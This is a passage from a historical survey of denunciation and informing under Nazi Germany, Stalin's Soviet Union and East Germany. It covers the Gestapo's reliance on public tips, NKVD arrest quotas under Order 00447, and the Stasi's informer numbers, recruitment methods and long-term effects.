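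The thesis is much weaker for organised resistance. Mallmann and Paul call denunciation almost useless against underground groups. Yet they also report that denunciations lay behind 69.5 per cent of the cases that the Saarbrücken prosecutor classed as treason or high treason. The most likely explanation is that "high treason" covered much more than conspiracy, including acts that neighbours could easily report. Stackhouse found that in the mid-1930s people could face this charge for singing communist songs or for saying "Heil Moscow" instead of "Heil Hitler".

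Frei regards the Gestapo's campaign against the real underground groups as highly effective. By 1935 or 1936 the Gestapo had largely destroyed the Communist Party's underground structures across Germany, and between October 1935 and May 1936 it arrested 7,266 communists and Social Democrats. In southern Bavaria it used a former communist to set up new resistance groups so that it could destroy them.

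Mallmann and Paul are less impressed, since the Saarbrücken office never caught an entire group through its informers and had lost its useful ones by the spring of 1937. Mallmann adds that no informer got into the communist networks that re-formed in Thuringia during the war. The Gestapo's success varied by region, but where it succeeded, it did so through a few well-placed informers rather than because the public was watching.

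Deportation depended least on denunciation, because the Gestapo already knew from existing records where most Jews lived. Tips mattered for finding people who were missing from these records, such as the two girls in Frankfurt, or who had gone into hiding. In Berlin the Gestapo also used about 20 Jewish "catchers" to hunt for people in hiding. The catchers hoped to save themselves and their families from deportation. The Gestapo gave them weapons and official papers and exempted them from wearing the yellow star.

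Dörner therefore thinks it is wrong to portray the Gestapo as a struggling bureaucracy. It pursued the murder of Europe's Jews with devastating effectiveness. Police who could not hear what people said at home could still organise mass deportations, because they had lists of whom to deport.

### Common ground

Both sides can accept that the Gestapo was never all-knowing and needed the public's help to punish private talk and private relationships. They can also accept that only a minority of Germans helped, that most of those who did were free to stay silent, and that the regime defined the offences and decided what happened to the accused. But denunciation was not the foundation of all Nazi policing. If Germans had stopped reporting one another, many grumblers and couples would have escaped punishment, but the Gestapo could still have attacked the communist underground and deported most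 of the Jews on its lists.

Historians still dispute how far denunciation shows support for the regime. *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (1997) argues that the evidence should make historians rethink what they mean by willingness, consent and support in a modern dictatorship. In one of Mallmann and Paul's cases, a working-class woman in Saarbrücken reported her husband, a former communist, for listening to enemy radio because she wanted to make room for her lover. She told her son that his father would go away and that he would get a much better one. She helped the Gestapo without necessarily believing in anything it stood for, and a convinced Nazi could withhold help by keeping quiet about a friend's jokes.

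## The Soviet Union under Stalin: citizens' letters and arrests by quota

In the Soviet Union of the 1930s, denunciations often reached officials in their ordinary mail. People wrote to party leaders, state offices and newspapers to ask for a residence permit, appeal against a sentence, complain about food shortages or accuse someone. They had few other ways to right a wrong, because the courts were weak and the regime disliked collective protest. The regime was wary even of letters from groups, and in the 1935 files of Andrei Zhdanov, the party chief in Leningrad, letters from individuals outnumber them by about 15 to one.

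Fitzpatrick (1996), in *Supplicants and Citizens*, reports that Leningrad's party and state offices received about 1,000 letters a day in 1936, probably not counting those sent to the police. Zhdanov received 150 to 200 of them. The peasant newspaper *Krest'ianskaia gazeta* received almost 1,000 a day in 1935, and the state prosecutor's office was receiving 1,500 complaints a day in mid-1939. These totals include every kind of letter, so they don't show how many people wrote denunciations. Fitzpatrick also warns that her own collection of some hundreds of letters may overrepresent denunciations and letters from peasants and women, because she was researching those subjects.

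### Who accused whom

Communists often accused one another of disloyalty. Some sincerely suspected a comrade, while others, Fitzpatrick writes elsewhere, had noticed that calling someone an "enemy of the people" was a good way to get rid of him. Even more often, ordinary citizens, usually outside the party, wrote letters accusing their bosses of embezzlement, bullying, bribe-taking or favouring relatives. They wanted the boss removed, and Fitzpatrick compares them to whistle-blowers.

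Accusers could use class origin against almost anyone. The regime distrusted kulaks (its name for better-off peasants), priests, tsarist officials and veterans of the anti-Bolshevik White armies of the civil war, whatever they had done since. People denounced students for having kulak fathers. People also denounced others to get better housing, and the satirical magazine *Krokodil* joked about this at the end of the decade. In the joke, a man complains to his wife that he denounced Galkin, but Balkin turned out to have the bigger room.

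Many letters got some official response. According to party figures that Fitzpatrick cites, *Krest'ianskaia gazeta* published less than 1 per cent of the letters it received in 1937 and 1938, but it sent almost 60 per cent out for investigation and had a reported outcome for 33 per cent. But if the higher authorities sent a complaint back to the district it came from, the writer might be punished instead of the boss.

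*Personal and Political* (Lomb, 2016) describes how members of the Red Column collective farm in the Kirov region, north-east of Moscow, tried to get rid of their chairman, Nikolai Lozhkin, in 1935 and 1936. They complained mainly that he was rude and arrogant, mistreated them and showed off his possessions. To strengthen their case, they added that he associated with kulaks and White Guards. Lozhkin and his supporters wrote to party officials and newspapers that his accusers were the kulaks and White Guards, and wanted revenge because the farm had expelled them. The district party committee also wanted him out, for its own reasons. He lost his post, and the farm's leaders went on trial in 1937.

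Lomb thinks everyone involved, up to the regional party committee, understood the political labels as a tactic. Once Lozhkin was gone, the district committee did not look for more enemies on the farm. Like many of the Düsseldorf denouncers Mann studied, the farmers used the state in a quarrel of their own. But they targeted a superior, whereas the Düsseldorf accusers usually reported people of their own class.

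### Pavlik Morozov

Soviet children grew up with a hero who had denounced his own father. In the story they learned, Pavlik Morozov belonged to the Young Pioneers, the Communist children's organisation, in Gerasimovka, a poor village near the border between the Urals and Siberia. His father, Trofim, chaired the village council and sold identity papers to kulaks whom the state had deported to the area, and Pavlik reported him. In September 1932, when Pavlik was about 13, members of his father's family murdered him and his younger brother Fyodor in the woods in revenge. The writer Maxim Gorky praised the boy in 1933, and a cult grew around him, with songs, plays and, in 1948, a monument in Moscow. According to the University of Oxford's *Pavlik Morozov*, children wrote letters demanding vengeance on his killers and promising to follow his example.

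Little of this story has held up. In *Denouncer No. 001* (1995), the writer Yury Druzhnikov argued that the village had no Pioneers, that Pavlik acted out of resentment after his father left the family for another woman, and that the political police killed him so they could put kulaks on trial. The historian Catriona Kelly, who gained access to the secret case file, found no reason to blame the police for the murder, but the file does show how they changed the explanation for it. According to Kirschenbaum's (2006) review of Kelly's *Comrade Pavlik*, the local police first thought the boys had died in a village quarrel. Within days, officers of the OGPU, the political police of the time, arrived and investigators began looking for a conspiracy of wealthy peasants. The denunciation of the father became prominent about two months later, when the national press took up the story.

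Kelly's best guess is that a cousin and another young villager killed Pavlik because he was always telling tales and they had quarrelled over a piece of horse harness. Her book treated the claim that he denounced his father as unproven, but Kelly (2010) says in *Polychronicon 139* that he almost certainly never did.

Fitzpatrick finds that denunciations of relatives, which the legend praised, were comparatively rare in the 1930s, largely because an "enemy of the people" in the family put everyone else in it at risk. In 1937 the party expelled one member for having "socially alien" connections, even though he had dutifully denounced his father-in-law as a kulak years earlier.

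### Did denunciations drive the Great Terror?

The Great Terror of 1937 and 1938 was by far the most violent period of Soviet political policing in peacetime. *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015) gives totals of 1.7 million arrests and 1.5 million convictions between October 1936 and November 1938, including 740,000 death sentences. A common explanation for the Terror is that citizens denounced one another in huge numbers and the police followed up their accusations.

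There is good evidence that many people denounced others, especially at work. Factory workers accused managers, students accused professors, and rival officials accused each other. Poliakovskii, who worked at the "Bolshevik" factory, later confessed that he and a friend used to go to party meetings with prepared lists of people to accuse, and that frightened members would slip out when the two appeared. Lomb cites Wendy Goldman's study of Moscow factories, *Inventing the Enemy*, which describes a culture of denunciation that kept itself going. The same people often wrote accusations, investigated them and suffered from them.

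People could also be killed for what they said in private, and the police relied on listeners to report it, much as the Gestapo did. An elderly photographer told his apprentices that photographic paper had been better before the revolution. One of them denounced him, and the authorities executed him in December 1937.

But the party organised some of the accusations made at work. Early in 1937 the Politburo, its top committee, secretly told factory managers to hold monthly meetings at which model workers could criticise and accuse them. In several plants the workers grew so tired of giving up their free time that they tried to shorten the process by nominating a list of managers as "wreckers", or saboteurs, and voting to approve it.

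### Order 00447

The largest killings started with an order from Moscow. In *Lenin's Brain*, Gregory describes a top-secret telegram of 3 July 1937 in which Stalin gave 65 regions five days to list enemies "to be shot" and to staff troikas, three-man panels that could sentence people without a normal trial.

On 30 July Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the NKVD (the political police from 1934), signed Operational Order 00447, which set out how the operation would work. Ezhov's *Mass Repressions* (1937), an English text of the order, lists the targets as former kulaks, people with earlier political convictions, church activists, former members of opposition groups and criminals. *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) includes horse thieves and professional smugglers among the criminals. The order divided the targets into two categories. The "most active" were to be shot, and the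 rest were to spend eight to ten years in camps. The operation was to begin on 5 August and last four months.

Ezhov gave each region a quota for both categories of arrest. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* lists the totals by republic, and readers can use them to work out the figure for the smaller republics.

| | To be shot | To be sent to camps |
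|---|---|---|
| Russia | 47,450 | 142,150 |
| Ukraine | 8,000 | 20,800 |
| Kazakhstan | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Other republics | 8,000 | 25,050 |
| Prisoners in NKVD labour camps | 10,000 | – |
| **Initial quota** | **75,950** | **193,000** |
| **Sentenced by November 1938** | **387,000** | **380,000** |

Regional party and police chiefs kept asking Moscow for higher quotas. The operation ran for about 16 months, and the troikas sentenced five times as many people to death as Ezhov had first planned. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) argues that the regions influenced the choice of target groups as well as the numbers, but that their role remained subordinate to Moscow's. Much of the pressure from below therefore came from officials. The operation accounts for roughly half of the Terror's death sentences, and separate campaigns against Germans,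 Poles and other groups added many more.

To fill the quotas, the police could start with people they already knew about. Local organisations kept lists of people with suspect pasts, such as former priests, White officers and members of banned parties. These lists probably helped supply two groups that a troika in Saratov sentenced at the end of 1937. The first was nine peasants, eight of them from the same village. Five were former kulaks, four of whom had been deported and had then either escaped or served out their sentences. The second group, 20 townspeople, included 11 who had served in the White armies, three former tsarist policemen and four sons of traders or other prosperous families. The troika condemned 17 of the 29 to death and gave the others ten years. It charged them with "anti-Soviet activity", which seems to have meant things they had said, but it did not record what they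 had said.

Interrogation then produced more names. Officers made a prisoner confess to belonging to a conspiracy and name the other members, whom they arrested and questioned in turn. If every prisoner gives $m$ new names and the police arrest all of them, one initial arrest leads after $k$ rounds to a total of

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^k$$

people in custody. With two new names per prisoner, that makes 63 people after five rounds. In practice the names would overlap and some prisoners would give none, but even a low number of new names per prisoner can fill a quota quickly. As in Mann's sample, the citizens' share would depend on whether one counted investigations or people, since a letter behind the first arrest would directly account for only one of the 63.

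### How much did the quotas depend on citizens?

No count of Soviet cases comparable to Mann's seems to exist, so the share of arrests that began with citizens' letters is uncertain. But the design of order 00447 suggests that the share was fairly small in that operation. Regions had five days to draw up their first lists, which left little time to wait for letters. Letter-writers typically accused farm chairmen or factory bosses, whereas the order targeted former kulaks, clergy and thieves. And the 10,000 people whom the NKVD was to shoot in its own camps were already prisoners.

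The number of letters does not rule out a larger share. The troikas sentenced about 1,600 people a day under the order, and a single office in Moscow could receive nearly that many complaints a day, although most were not denunciations of the people the NKVD wanted. Citizens may also have contributed indirectly, because old denunciations stayed in police and party files. Someone a neighbour had called a kulak in 1930 could have been put on a list in 1937 for that reason. If this happened often, the public helped to choose the victims through denunciations made years earlier.

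Even if letters started many of the arrests, the police could have met their quotas without them. Suppose a district has to arrest 500 people and letters supply 50 of the names. If nobody writes, its officers can take another 50 from their lists or get them from prisoners. The letters affect who is arrested but not how many. A citizen who kept quiet about a neighbour might save him, but the police would then arrest someone else to fill the quota.

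The NKVD could convict a man because of his past, which was already on file, and add a vague charge of anti-Soviet talk. The Gestapo depended more on denouncers when it pursued forbidden jokes, because it needed to know who had told one. The closest German parallel to the NKVD's method is the deportation of the Jews, for which the Gestapo also worked mainly from existing records. When Soviet police punished a particular remark, as in the photographer's case, they still needed someone who had heard it.

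Some officials tried to obstruct the arrests. Regional leaders and factory directors moved threatened subordinates to other cities, gave them money for lawyers or blocked their expulsion from the party. These methods had often worked before, but by the middle of 1937 Moscow was treating such protection as a crime. Ivan Nosov, the party leader in Ivanovo, refused to approve the arrest of some former supporters of Trotsky and was himself accused of protecting them. Because an official who refused could become the next suspect, refusing was far more dangerous than staying silent was for a neighbour.

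### Informers and reports on public opinion

The NKVD also recruited informers, who reported regularly on what people were saying. Its Leningrad branch used their reports to write summaries of the public mood for party leaders. In the winter of 1936–37, when food was short, it also quoted private letters it had intercepted. People wrote more freely in these letters than to officials. One woman in Vologda asked her husband whether the leaders in Moscow even knew about the bread queues.

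Informers' reports were useful for more than finding people to arrest. In 1936 the regime organised public discussions of a new constitution, and attendance was practically compulsory. People said little unexpected in the meetings, but the police also recorded what they said in the corridors afterwards.

Such reports varied in quality. Some Soviet officials who summarized public opinion identified the occasional denunciation they used and commented on its reliability. The people who supplied the reports had to show that they had not become "blinded" to counter-revolution, so they had a reason to notice hostile remarks and perhaps to exaggerate them. Gestapo files have a different weakness, because most grumbling never appeared in them.

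### Warnings under the later KGB

After Stalin's death, the political police, by then called the KGB, dealt with many minor offenders by warning them. Harrison, in *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour*, describes this practice in Soviet Lithuania from the 1950s to the 1980s. The KGB regarded small breaches of political and social rules as a first step towards serious crimes against the state and as a bad example to others. It called in people it judged confused or misled for a "preventive discussion" and warned them, but it did not extend this milder treatment to people it considered anti-Soviet by conviction. The Gestapo had similarly distinguished between loyal Germans who grumbled and committed opponents.

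*If you do not change your behavior* (Nazrullaeva and Harrison, 2025) compares the people who attracted the KGB's attention in Lithuania in the late 1950s with those who did so in the 1970s. By the 1970s, a larger proportion were people Nazrullaeva and Harrison call "unknown risks", who had nothing suspicious in their background or personal records. The KGB had become interested in them because of their behavior, which it blamed on harmful foreign influences. Ezhov's officers could find a former kulak on a list, but the KGB could learn about someone with a clean record only if its own officers or someone else noticed what he was doing.

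## How large the Stasi was and what its informers added

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, also tried to have someone in place to notice people with clean records. On 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened, it had 91,015 full-time staff. The usual estimate for that year is 189,000 informers, whom the Stasi called unofficial collaborators, or IMs (*inoffizieller Mitarbeiter*). In a population of about 16.5 million, that was roughly one employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 90.

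The Stasi had 91,015 employees, so it does not fit the claim that secret police relied on informers instead of staff. Many of these employees did work other than policing opinion, so comparing the total with the number of Gestapo officers would exaggerate the difference. In *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from Germany's federal archive, the historian Jens Gieseke gives a breakdown of the staff from the 1980s. Guards made up 22 per cent, and another 22 per cent did typing, supply and other administrative work. Only 15 per cent were "political-operative" officers, the group closest to detectives. That is still about 13,700 officers, or one for every 1,200 inhabitants, some 20 times the Gestapo's density in Prussia in 1935, when it had one officer for every 25,000 people.

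### How both numbers grew

| End of year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 2,700 (estimate) |
| 1957 | 14,442 |
| 1968 | 36,555 |
| 1977 | 66,510 |
| 1982 | 81,495 |
| 1989 (October) | 91,015 |

The table slightly overstates the growth, because the Stasi's statistics included its guard regiment only from 1963 and its full-time informers only from 1986. Excluding these two groups, the Stasi had about 77,500 employees in 1989, still roughly five times as many as in 1957.

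The staff grew fastest between 1968 and 1982, when it more than doubled. In these years East Germany signed a treaty with West Germany and won diplomatic recognition abroad. More Western diplomats, journalists and visitors arrived, and the Stasi wanted to watch them and the East Germans they met. Its counter-espionage department in Berlin grew from 256 people to 988. Gieseke finds no direct link between hiring and actual threats to the regime. The Stasi kept expanding after the Wall went up in 1961, for example, although the closed border had made its task easier. In January 1983 Erich Mielke, the minister since 1957, ordered a freeze. The economy was in trouble, and he thought having so many employees was itself a security risk. Even so, the total kept growing until 1987.

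The number of informers rose less steadily. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi archive, the network expanded around the uprising of June 1953, just before the building of the Wall, and again during détente. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who compiled the standard statistics, puts the peak at 203,000 in 1977, excluding those who worked for foreign intelligence. The comparable figure for 1989 is about 173,000. Since the staff grew by more than a third over the same period, the Stasi went from about three informers per employee to about two.

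The evidence for this apparent shift towards professionals is weak. In *Rezension*, a review of Müller-Enbergs's book, Vollnhals (2009) notes that the 1977 figure is extrapolated from very thin sources. Firm totals exist only for 1983 to 1985 and for 1988.

### What the informers did

The Stasi sorted its informers by function. The figures below are for 1988 and come from the Stasi-Mediathek and the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, the Bundestag's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (2013).

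| Category | Function | Number |
|---|---|---|
| IMS and FIM | Reporting on a workplace, institution or area; leading other informers | about 98,000 |
| IME | Special tasks, such as expert advice or observation | 7,167 |
| IMB | Contact with suspected enemies | about 3,900 |
| **Stasi's own total** | | **109,281** |
| GMS | Openly loyal citizens who helped with various tasks | about 33,000 |
| IMK | Lending a flat, address or telephone for secret use | about 30,000 |
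| Foreign intelligence | Espionage, and support for it at home | about 15,000 |

The 98,000 figure comes from subtracting the IMEs and IMBs from the Stasi's own total. The groups add up to about 187,000, and the published total of 189,000 also includes a few smaller groups, such as prisoners who informed on their cellmates.

The Stasi-Mediathek describes the IMBs as the most important category, yet they made up only about 2 per cent of the network. The Gestapo had also used a small number of well-placed informers against the underground, but it lacked the Stasi's tens of thousands of others who reported on ordinary workplaces and institutions. Coverage was densest where the regime had most to fear, as in the army. The department responsible for the army watched just under 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees, and in 1987 it ran 22,585 informers, according to another Stasi-Mediathek entry.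 That is about one for every 13 people, although some informers came from outside the army.

Much of what informers told the Stasi was of little use. In June 1989 an officer planned a half-hour meeting at the flat of an archivist code-named "Zentrum". The archivist felt unwell, so they put off most of their business. His wife, who had just come back from visiting her brother in West Germany, told the officer that people there thought more of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, than of their own chancellor, and that the range of goods in the shops had impressed her. The officer noted that none of this was of operational value.

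### 189,000 or 109,000?

Müller-Enbergs published his figure of 189,000 in 2008. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that it replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. In 2013 the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, who worked at the Stasi archive, argued in his book *Stasi konkret* that the right number was 109,000.

The lower number is the Stasi's own total in the table. Kowalczuk pointed out that Mielke's annual summaries left out the GMS and the people who lent flats. He argued that Stasi officers had often rented the flats themselves under a cover story, and that many GMS dealt with the Stasi much as any official would. He also questioned the treatment of foreign-intelligence informers in the higher figure. The government conceded that the Stasi might already have included these 15,000 people in its 109,281.

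The government nevertheless stood by the figure of 189,000 as the current state of research. German law treats anyone who agreed to supply the Stasi with information as an unofficial collaborator, whatever category the Stasi put them in. In 2002 a Berlin court applied this even to people who lent the Stasi their flats, on the grounds that they told it when the flats were available.

The BStU, the office that ran the archive, then tested Kowalczuk's objections against the files. Its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) found 502 usable files on secret meeting places, 49 per cent of which involved no civilian informer. The figure of 30,000 probably already leaves out most places without an informer, because the Stasi registered them separately from 1983 and a check of 182 index cards found only four mistakes. The 49 per cent therefore probably supports Kowalczuk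 less than it seems to. The report suggests that officers may have destroyed more of the files on real people in autumn 1989, which would explain why so many of the flats in the sample had no informer.

Kowalczuk's point about the GMS had stronger support. The archive examined the files of all 144 GMS who worked with the Stasi's county office in Nordhausen at the end of 1988. Thirteen had no reports in their files, and another 51 had reported only on official business. But 43 had also reported on their leisure time, which usually went well beyond their duties.

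These samples give a rough estimate of how many people supplied information that the Stasi would not have received through official channels. In Nordhausen, 80 of the 144 GMS did so. Of the 257 real people behind the secret meeting places, 71 delivered reports as well as lending their rooms. If both shares held nationwide, about 18,000 GMS and 8,000 lenders would have reported. Adding them to the 109,281 gives about 136,000 people, or 151,000 if the foreign-intelligence informers were a separate group. Neither sample is representative, so the estimate only suggests that the true number lies between the two published figures.

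The number of active informers was probably lower on any definition, because the statistics count files, and BStU researchers found many that had lain untouched for long periods. So 189,000 is a reasonable figure for everyone the Stasi had registered as cooperating in secret, while 109,000 is closer to the number it expected to report on other people. Even at the lower figure, there was one informer for every 150 inhabitants, a far denser network than the Gestapo had in Nuremberg.

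### What informers added to the Stasi's other sources

Informers did not save the Stasi much staff, because an officer had to recruit each of them, arrange meetings and write up what they said. Zwie-Gespräch (1994), a periodical about the Stasi's legacy, puts the number of handlers in 1988 at about 12,000, which works out at nine informers each, excluding the GMS and the people who lent flats.

The Stasi also had departments for opening letters and tapping telephones. Between 1968 and 1982 the staff of the telephone department grew by 271 per cent, more than twice as fast as the Stasi as a whole, while the department that watched the churches and the opposition grew by only 78 per cent. It is harder to say how much the Stasi learned from these methods. According to Wolff (2014), in *Zwischen Beharrungskraft und Umbruch*, Kowalczuk compared the reported volume of letter checks with the staff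 available to do them and concluded that the reports were inflated. Like other offices in the planned economy, Stasi offices exaggerated their results. Wolff thinks the Stasi's power came partly from the illusion that it was always present, which Germans had also believed of the Gestapo.

Many officials passed on information as part of their jobs. In Nordhausen the Stasi had routine contacts with the police, customs, the army's local office and the county council. It usually dealt openly with the head of a factory or institution, and often recruited the deputy in secret. The Stasi could then probably use the deputy to check what the head had said and to learn what the head preferred to leave out.

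Some people helped the Stasi without appearing in these counts. Someone who answered an officer's questions about a neighbour, but did not agree to keep supplying information, was not an unofficial collaborator under the law. East Germans could also denounce others to the Stasi, the police, the party or an employer without being asked.

Historians have studied unprompted denunciation far less in East Germany than under the Nazis. In 2009 Vollnhals still saw a need for research on how ready East Germans were to denounce one another. The informer statistics cannot fill this gap. If an officer recruits a man who has written in to complain about a colleague, the man's later reports count as an informer's work, although he began as a volunteer. A low number of denunciations in the files might therefore mean only that the Stasi had already recruited many of the people willing to talk. It would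 not prove that East Germans were more loyal to one another than Germans had been in the 1930s.

Another reason informers were probably more useful to the Stasi than denouncers is that an officer could ask an informer to find out who attended a particular church group, whereas denouncers report what they happen to have noticed or what angers them. Informers also let the Stasi watch people whom nobody disliked enough to denounce.

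### Long-run effects on trust and income

The density of informers varied from place to place. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, it was highest in the south-eastern district of Cottbus. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used such differences to estimate how spying affected East Germans after reunification.

Simply comparing regions would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or distrustful and might have done badly anyway. The economists therefore compared areas on either side of administrative borders, since neighbouring places should be alike in most other ways. They combined this with an instrumental variable, a method that uses only the part of a difference that comes from an outside cause, in this case the way the Stasi organised its regional administration. If one district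 office recruited more heavily than the next, people just inside its border lived among more informers for reasons that had little to do with their own town.

In a simplified version with two neighbouring areas, the estimated effect is

$$\beta = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta s}$$

where $\Delta s$ is the difference in informers per 1,000 inhabitants that arises from the Stasi's administration, and $\Delta y$ is the resulting difference in an outcome such as income. To take invented numbers, if one side has two more informers per 1,000 people and incomes there are 1 per cent lower, each additional informer per 1,000 people lowers income by half a per cent.

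The study found that a higher density of spies led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions, as well as lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

This is better evidence of harm than a plain correlation, but it depends on places on either side of the borders differing mainly in how heavily the Stasi spied on them. If district party leaders also ran their economies differently, that could explain some of the effect. Districts with more informers may also have had more officers, in which case the estimate reflects surveillance as a whole rather than informers alone. It is also unclear how much of the damage to trust came from the spying itself and how much from learning about it later, when people could read their files and find out which friends had informed on them.

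### Why the network could not save the regime in 1989

In the autumn of 1989 the Stasi did not lack information about its opponents. The Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* describes how its informers had infiltrated opposition groups. They went on reporting as the unrest grew. But informers are most useful while opposition is small and secret. An officer who hears about a meeting of 20 people can intimidate them one by one, but a crowd in the street is visible without informers. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, while the Stasi had 2,440 employees in the entire Leipzig district, including office workers.

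The size of the crowds also made it less dangerous to be recognised. If the police can arrest 500 people at random, someone in a crowd of 1,000 has a 50 per cent chance of arrest, but in a crowd of 70,000 the chance is below 1 per cent. Better information about who was marching would not have changed this. The regime still had its informers, but it could no longer rely on having enough police or soldiers willing to use force, or leaders willing to order it.

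The new government under Hans Modrow planned to keep part of the Stasi as two smaller services. Under pressure from public protests, Modrow announced on 12 January 1990 that there would be no new secret services before the coming elections. The foreign-intelligence branch had until June to dissolve itself, but almost all other staff had lost their jobs by the end of March. Citizens' committees supervised the closure as best they could.

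## How the Stasi recruited, handled and lost its informers

The Stasi preferred to choose its informers itself. Under its 1952 guidelines, officers were to be especially careful with anyone who volunteered. People who denounced a neighbour to the Gestapo went to the police on their own initiative, whereas a Stasi officer usually made the first approach, often after studying the person for months.

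Miller (1997), in *The Stasi legacy*, describes this process through the cases of ten former informers, whom she interviewed in 1994 and 1995. She also read the Stasi's files on eight of them. One informer, whom she calls "Rolf", was a museum employee from a small town in Saxony. The Stasi took 13 years to recruit him, then lost him because he could not bring himself to inform on someone he knew.

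### Choosing and vetting a candidate

The Stasi first noticed Rolf in 1973, when another informer reported that he had contacts in the West. Officers suspected him of spying but could not confirm it, and in 1983 they reclassified him as a possible informer. He was a keen environmentalist and knew other environmentalists whom the Stasi wanted to watch. Like the Gestapo, the Stasi preferred to recruit someone a group already trusted.

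Officers were supposed to start with a task and then find someone who could do it. The Stasi guideline *Richtlinie 1/68* (MfS, 1968) required them to check first that no existing informer could do the job. The candidate also had to be suitable, reliable, honest and likely to agree. In practice, many officers recruited whoever was easiest to get. Mielke complained that they recruited people first and decided how to use them later. The rules discouraged recruiting members of the ruling party, the SED, who were supposed to help the state anyway, but a Stasi study from 1968 found that party members made up 40.7 per cent of informers.

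Vetting was secret and usually took a year or more, according to Müller-Enbergs's *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work* (2023). An officer needed his superior's permission to begin. For specialists and senior officials, the MfS's *Richtlinie 1/58* (1958) required approval from the head of a district office or department, or from a deputy. Vetting was meant to keep out enemy agents and dishonest people. If a candidate was going to lend the Stasi a flat for meetings, officers also checked the other residents of the building.

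The files were often much thinner than the rules required. In 1973 researchers at the Stasi's law school examined vetting reports and found that only 15 per cent assessed whether the candidate was reliable and honest, and only 34 per cent assessed whether he was likely to cooperate. Most listed outward facts, such as his job and contacts, and left out his personality.

### From the first talk to the pledge

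The same researchers surveyed 60 Stasi units on how officers first approached candidates. They went to the candidate's home or workplace in 34 per cent of cases, sent a letter in 33 per cent, telephoned in 17 per cent and used a third person in 16 per cent. Most people who got a letter thought they had an appointment with the ordinary police. The deception gave them no time to prepare a refusal or tell anyone, and it could also frighten them. One man spent the half hour before his appointment trying to think of anything he might have done wrong in his life. Miller suggests that people this frightened may have agreed more readily out of relief that they were not in trouble.

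At Rolf's first talk, in August 1986, officers asked whether he had noticed anything suspicious near a Soviet military training ground where he often went to study nature. He said he had been surprised to see so many cars there, since driving was forbidden. They told him this was exactly the kind of information they needed. He then signed a promise not to tell anyone about the conversation.

The officers opened the recruitment meeting by discussing the recent Reykjavik summit between the American and Soviet leaders, then turned to pollution. They knew that Rolf thought East Germany was doing too little about it but still believed the state could change. So they presented informing as a way to protect peace and the environment. Miller calls this technique a *Sinn-Angebot*, or "offer of meaning", a term she borrows from the writer Günter Kunert. Rolf told her he had been almost convinced that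 informing was a good thing to do.

Recruits usually confirmed their agreement in writing and took a cover name. The document often mentioned legal penalties for breaking the agreement, and some officers toasted the signing with champagne. "Thaer", a West German whom Miller interviewed, had doubts after signing but felt that the matter was settled. Officers could skip the document if it might scare someone off. The novelist Christa Wolf agreed to cooperate in the 1950s but became visibly uncomfortable when officers mentioned secrecy, so they did not ask her to sign anything.

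Officers also tried to get a first piece of information straight away. When they recruited "Theodor", an army communications officer, in November 1975, he wanted to avoid reporting on his family and people close to him. They told him this was incompatible with the work, and he gave way and immediately began to talk about his family. His first assignment included a report on a lieutenant-colonel's family, political views, travel, hobbies and "passions". An informer who had already given way once probably found it harder to refuse the next time.

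### Meetings, reports and checks

After the pledge, the handler and informer met regularly, often in a flat the Stasi used for this purpose. Guidelines from the 1950s told officers to keep the flat clean and tidy and to offer food or drink, and suggested sweets for women. Theodor and his handler could arrange a meeting by including an agreed phrase about a series of slides in an ordinary message.

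Informers were not supposed to know about one another, which let a handler compare two informers' accounts of the same event. The writer Rainer Schedlinski was once meeting his handler in a car park when he saw another writer, Sascha Anderson, coming towards him, and hid. Anderson had already seen him and guessed why he was hiding, because Anderson worked for the same handler. The handler confirmed the guess and asked Anderson not to tell Schedlinski.

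Müller-Enbergs gives the clearest description of a Stasi honesty test, which was used on agents of foreign services whom the Stasi wanted to turn. Officers asked them for information that the Stasi could confirm, and the answers also gave it material to blackmail them with later. If a handler decided that an ordinary informer was lying, he could break off contact.

Handlers sometimes undermined their own sources. "Stephana" reported on religious groups and on a man who had applied to leave the country. Her handlers warned her several times to stop seeing him. Miller suspects that the friendship looked too genuine to them. But without it, Stephana would have had little to report about him.

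The officers who had asked Rolf about cars near a training ground soon wanted reports on people he knew, including Michael Beleites, an acquaintance whom the state had banned from travelling abroad. Rolf could not overcome his scruples and confessed to Beleites. Beleites asked him to meet in secret and write the reports with him, so that they could make Beleites look harmless and the Stasi might lift the travel ban. Rolf agreed, at some risk to himself, and eventually broke off contact with the Stasi.

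### What informers told the Stasi about their motives

The Stasi also asked informers why they cooperated. Manfred Hempel, a senior Stasi officer, surveyed informers in the Potsdam district for a doctoral dissertation he completed at the Stasi's law school in 1967. They answered a written questionnaire about their main reasons for agreeing to cooperate and could give more than one. Müller-Enbergs reports that 60.5 per cent named social necessity, meaning they thought society needed the work, while 49.1 per cent named a sense of moral duty and 39.9 per cent named practical goals.

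The survey also asked for their reasons at the time of the questionnaire:

| Main reason | When recruited | At the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Social necessity | 60.5% | 78.0% |
| Personal gain | 27.4% | 21.6% |
| Threats or blackmail | 23.4% | 12.6% |
| Self-satisfaction | 11.9% | 25.4% |

Self-satisfaction, which included the excitement of secret work, more than doubled. Hempel also found that 50.2 per cent remembered having moral doubts about the work at the start, but only 28.6 per cent still had them. He could not establish why the motives had changed, but thought the work itself was probably an important cause. Stephana's case fits this pattern. In May 1985 officers detained her for helping a friend who planned to seek asylum in the American embassy, and threatened her with prosecution. She had no sympathy for the state, yet she stayed with the Stasi until 1989 and, in Miller's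 judgement, became strongly attached to it.

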